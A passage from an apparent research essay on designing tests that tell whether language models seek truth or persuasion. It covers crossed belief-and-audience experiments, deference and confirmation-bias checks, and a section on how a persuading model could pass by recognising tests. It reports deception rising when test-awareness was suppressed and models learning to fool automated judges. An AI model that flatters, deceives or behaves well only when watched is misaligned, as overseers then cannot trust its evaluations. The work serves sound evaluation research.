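Detecting the falsehoods was easier. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge its own answers, it did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and needed less compute. These results are encouraging for comparing a model's beliefs with its claims. The trained courtroom prosecutors, by contrast, had become worse at recognising their own fabrications.

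Neutral questions can also fail to reveal what a model believes. A censored model can answer a neutral question with the official falsehood and then repeat it under pressure, so a test like MASK could record the falsehood as the model's belief and score the model as honest. Asking the neutral question several times would help only if the model sometimes answered truthfully.

A censored model gives the developer's preferred answer whatever the user hopes to hear, so censorship differs from persuasion. A tester could make the user's hopes part of the test by having some users welcome the official account and others reject it.

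### Varying belief and audience separately

A tester can check whether a model changes its claims to suit its audience by independently varying the facts and what the audience hopes is true. Suppose two phones differ only in that one has 5G, and the model is given product data that shows which one. Half the shoppers hope for 5G, while the rest distrust it and hope the phone lacks it. Each shopper asks about one of the phones. The table gives invented figures for how often the model claims that the phone has 5G.

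| | Claim is welcome | Claim is unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model believes the claim | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Model disbelieves the claim | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The effect of belief is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of welcome is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{(0.95-0.60)+(0.55-0.05)}{2} = 0.425$$

$$\text{welcome} = \frac{(0.95-0.55)+(0.60-0.05)}{2} = 0.475$$

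A perfectly honest model that always answered would score 1 for belief and 0 for welcome, while a complete flatterer would score 0 for belief and 1 for welcome. A model that said "yes" to everyone would score 0 on both, and the Bullshit Index gives no result in that case.

The model in the example responds both to the facts and to what shoppers hope for. With 100 conversations in each cell, the margin of error on the effect of welcome would be about 0.07, so there would be little doubt that the effect was real. Showing that welcome mattered *more* than belief would take many more conversations, about 750 in each of the two cells where belief and welcome conflict, because the gap between the two effects is only 0.05.

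Even then, the comparison would depend on how the tester set up the conversations. A shopper who pleads for good news puts more pressure on the model than one who mentions a mild hope, and a clear data sheet produces a firmer belief than a vague one. The tester would learn more by repeating the experiment with loans and medicines, increasing the penalty for false claims (for example, by deducting more points), and recording the penalty at which the model stops making them.

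The design is also best at detecting flatterers. An influence-seeker, which wants to change people's beliefs but doesn't care which ones, might tell them things they don't want to hear and get a negative score for welcome. An advocate's score would depend on whether its favoured belief was popular.

### Separating means from ends

To test whether a model values persuasion only as a means, the tester has to remove anything else the model could gain by persuading. In a sales test, for example, the sale must already be final, and the model must learn that nobody will rate its replies. If it still makes false claims, it may value persuasion for its own sake, or it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded.

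We can help separate these explanations by making the model give up points for a chance to change a belief. Suppose it earns points for answering product questions, and each extra message it sends the shopper takes up the time it could have used to answer one. In some conversations, the shopper wrongly believes the phone has 5G, and the model can send an extra message to correct them. In others, the shopper correctly believes the phone doesn't have 5G, and the model can send an extra message to mislead them.

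| What the system wants | Pays to correct the mistaken shopper | Pays to mislead the well-informed shopper |
|---|---|---|
| People to know the truth | Yes | No |
| Sales or ratings | No | No |
| People to believe that this phone has 5G | No | Yes |
| To change beliefs, whichever they are | Yes | Yes |

A test that offered only the chance to correct a mistake would not distinguish a system that seeks influence from one that cares about truth. A system that merely has a habit of flattery should send neither message, because neither would please the shopper.

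The results could still have other explanations. A model might correct the shopper because its developers reward corrections in general, or because it suspects someone is watching. The tester could vary the subject and what the model must give up, to see whether its choices stay consistent. A model with persuasion as a terminal goal should be willing to give things up to change beliefs across many subjects, even when sales, approval or other benefits don't explain its choices.

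### When a system believes what it says

These comparisons between belief and claim would not catch a system that believes its own arguments, or one that sincerely equates truth with what a community or an authority accepts. The tester has to check such a system's beliefs against the world, using questions where the accepted view conflicts with the evidence and the answer will become known later.

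Suppose an agriculture ministry announces an 80% chance that each of its new wheat varieties will survive the winter, while field trials suggest 30%. Forecasts can be graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. If 30% of the varieties survive, a system that repeats the ministry's figure scores 0.46, and one that follows the trials scores 0.21. The tester must choose the varieties before the winter, because selecting the ministry's failures afterwards would make any trust in experts look mistaken. The outcomes must also be too recent to appear in the system's training data.

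A system could fail this test because it is bad at forecasting. In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, models' Brier scores on real events ranged from 0.20 to 0.27, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and a crowd of people scored 0.15. The tester should also ask for forecasts based on the trials alone. If a system answers 30% from the trials but 80% once it learns the view of a ministry with a poor record, deference is a better explanation than poor forecasting.

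#### Predictable changes of mind

Another test needs no answer key. A rational agent that expected to be more confident tomorrow would already be more confident today, so it can't predict which way new evidence or reasoning will move it. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{after}} \mid p_{\text{before}}] = p_{\text{before}}$$

The tester records a model's confidence in many claims before and after it reasons about them, then checks whether the starting confidence predicts the change. If claims that start at 70% end at 78% on average, and claims that start at 30% end at 22%, the model's reasoning tends to strengthen whatever it already thought, which is confirmation bias. The truth-seeking post attributes this measure to He and colleagues (2025) and reports that models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and reviewing academic papers.

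The same logic applies to anything else the agent knew at the start. If a model knows the ministry's position before it reasons, and its confidence regularly ends up closer to that position, its reasoning is biased toward the ministry. A tester could also run the test on listeners. The post describes sycophancy as a model's replies tending to push users further in the direction they already leaned. A model that seeks influence would tend to push them the other way. Honest corrections can also make overconfident people less sure, so the tester would need to include listeners whose strong opinions are correct.

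A model that never changes its estimate passes this test, because the test detects only predictable changes. Noise can also hide a real bias, since an estimate that starts too high by chance will probably be lower the next time. The test is therefore most useful alongside questions with known outcomes.

### Whether truth-seeking is one trait

If models had a general preference for truth or for persuasion, different measures of that preference should correlate. The truth-seeking post found very little correlation. It developed workable measures for six of the seven failures it listed, but its attempt to measure vagueness failed. For example, it used a panel-like debate between models to judge whether an answer hid conceptual confusion, and the verdicts had a correlation of 0.595 with human verdicts. It measured consistency by how well another model could predict an answer from the first model's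 answers to other questions.

The researchers then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, the training didn't help or made performance on the other measure worse, and none of it made forecasts more accurate. Only two pairs of measures showed significant transfer. When the researchers varied the models' instructions, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at judging academic papers.

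There were some exceptions. For instance, rewarding accurate forecasts somewhat reduced a tendency to favour inoffensive answers over correct ones, which suggests that rewarding accuracy on checkable questions can improve behaviour on others. The researchers call the study preliminary, and noisy measures would make transfer look weaker than it is.

If the finding holds, no single score is enough to show that a model seeks the truth. A general preference for persuasion would also be harder to show, because a model that flatters users, hides its confusion and sticks to its first opinion may have three separate faults.

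### How a persuader could pass

A system that valued persuasion might try to convince its testers that it was honest. To do this, it would first have to recognise that it was being tested. Ren and colleagues tried to keep obvious signs of a test, such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", out of MASK, but the benchmark is now well known. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses MASK prompts as typical examples of text that looks like a test rather than a real conversation.

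Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than that of earlier Claude models. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere. The result doesn't prove that the model had been hiding a goal, since interfering with its activations could have other effects.

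Passing a test for honesty is weak evidence that a model values truth over persuasion if a model that values persuasion could recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model values persuasion over truth, and that an honest model would pass the test 95% of the time. If a persuader wouldn't recognise the test and would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the tester's estimate to about 7%. If a persuader would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%.

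A system's answers to neutral questions may not reflect its beliefs. A capable system could give answers that match what it plans to claim later, and so pass consistency checks even if those claims are false. It would find it harder to make its actions match false claims, because acting on them would lead to mistakes. Testers can therefore compare its claims with its forecasts and decisions as well as its answers, and use probes as a further check.

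Human judges are a third weak point. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4o as about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and as more collaborative when it argued for one. People who judge honesty by how a conversation feels would probably fail to notice when a model is good at persuading them.

Automated judges may have similar blind spots, and training against them could make the problem worse. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how severe undesirable behaviour is during training, and the company reduces the reward accordingly. As with the penalty on the courtroom prosecutors, the model being trained might only learn to deceive in ways that the judge doesn't notice. MASK limits this risk by asking its judge only what an answer claims, not how trustworthy it seems. Testers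 can also use a different judge and different questions from those used in training.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis would look doubtful if capable models whose training rewarded approval or sales kept stating their beliefs to people who didn't want to hear them and couldn't check them. In the crossed design, the effect of the model's belief on what it says would stay near 1, and the effect of whether the listener welcomes the claim would stay near 0. This evidence would be strongest if it came from realistic work that the models didn't recognise as a test, and if it held in medicine, finance and politics as well as in shops.

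It would also count against the hypothesis if models gave up points to correct listeners' mistakes, including mistakes the models had caused, but would not give up points to mislead anyone. If a model flattered people but stopped once approval no longer benefited it, that would count against persuasion as a terminal goal, but not as a means to other goals. Persuasion as a means could be just as harmful wherever approval still benefited the model.

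The most direct experiment would ask models trained as courtroom prosecutors to summarise evidence for a historian. If their summaries were balanced even when they could easily have slanted them, then training them to shift beliefs would have taught them how to persuade without making them value persuasion. The case against the hypothesis would be even stronger if larger models with more of this training slanted their summaries less than smaller ones.

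Scores in the mid-90s on MASK are good evidence that some leading models seldom contradict their stated beliefs under the kinds of pressure MASK applies. They are weaker evidence that these models value truth over persuasion, because a model could get the same score by evading questions, recognising the test, or believing whatever its audience believes.
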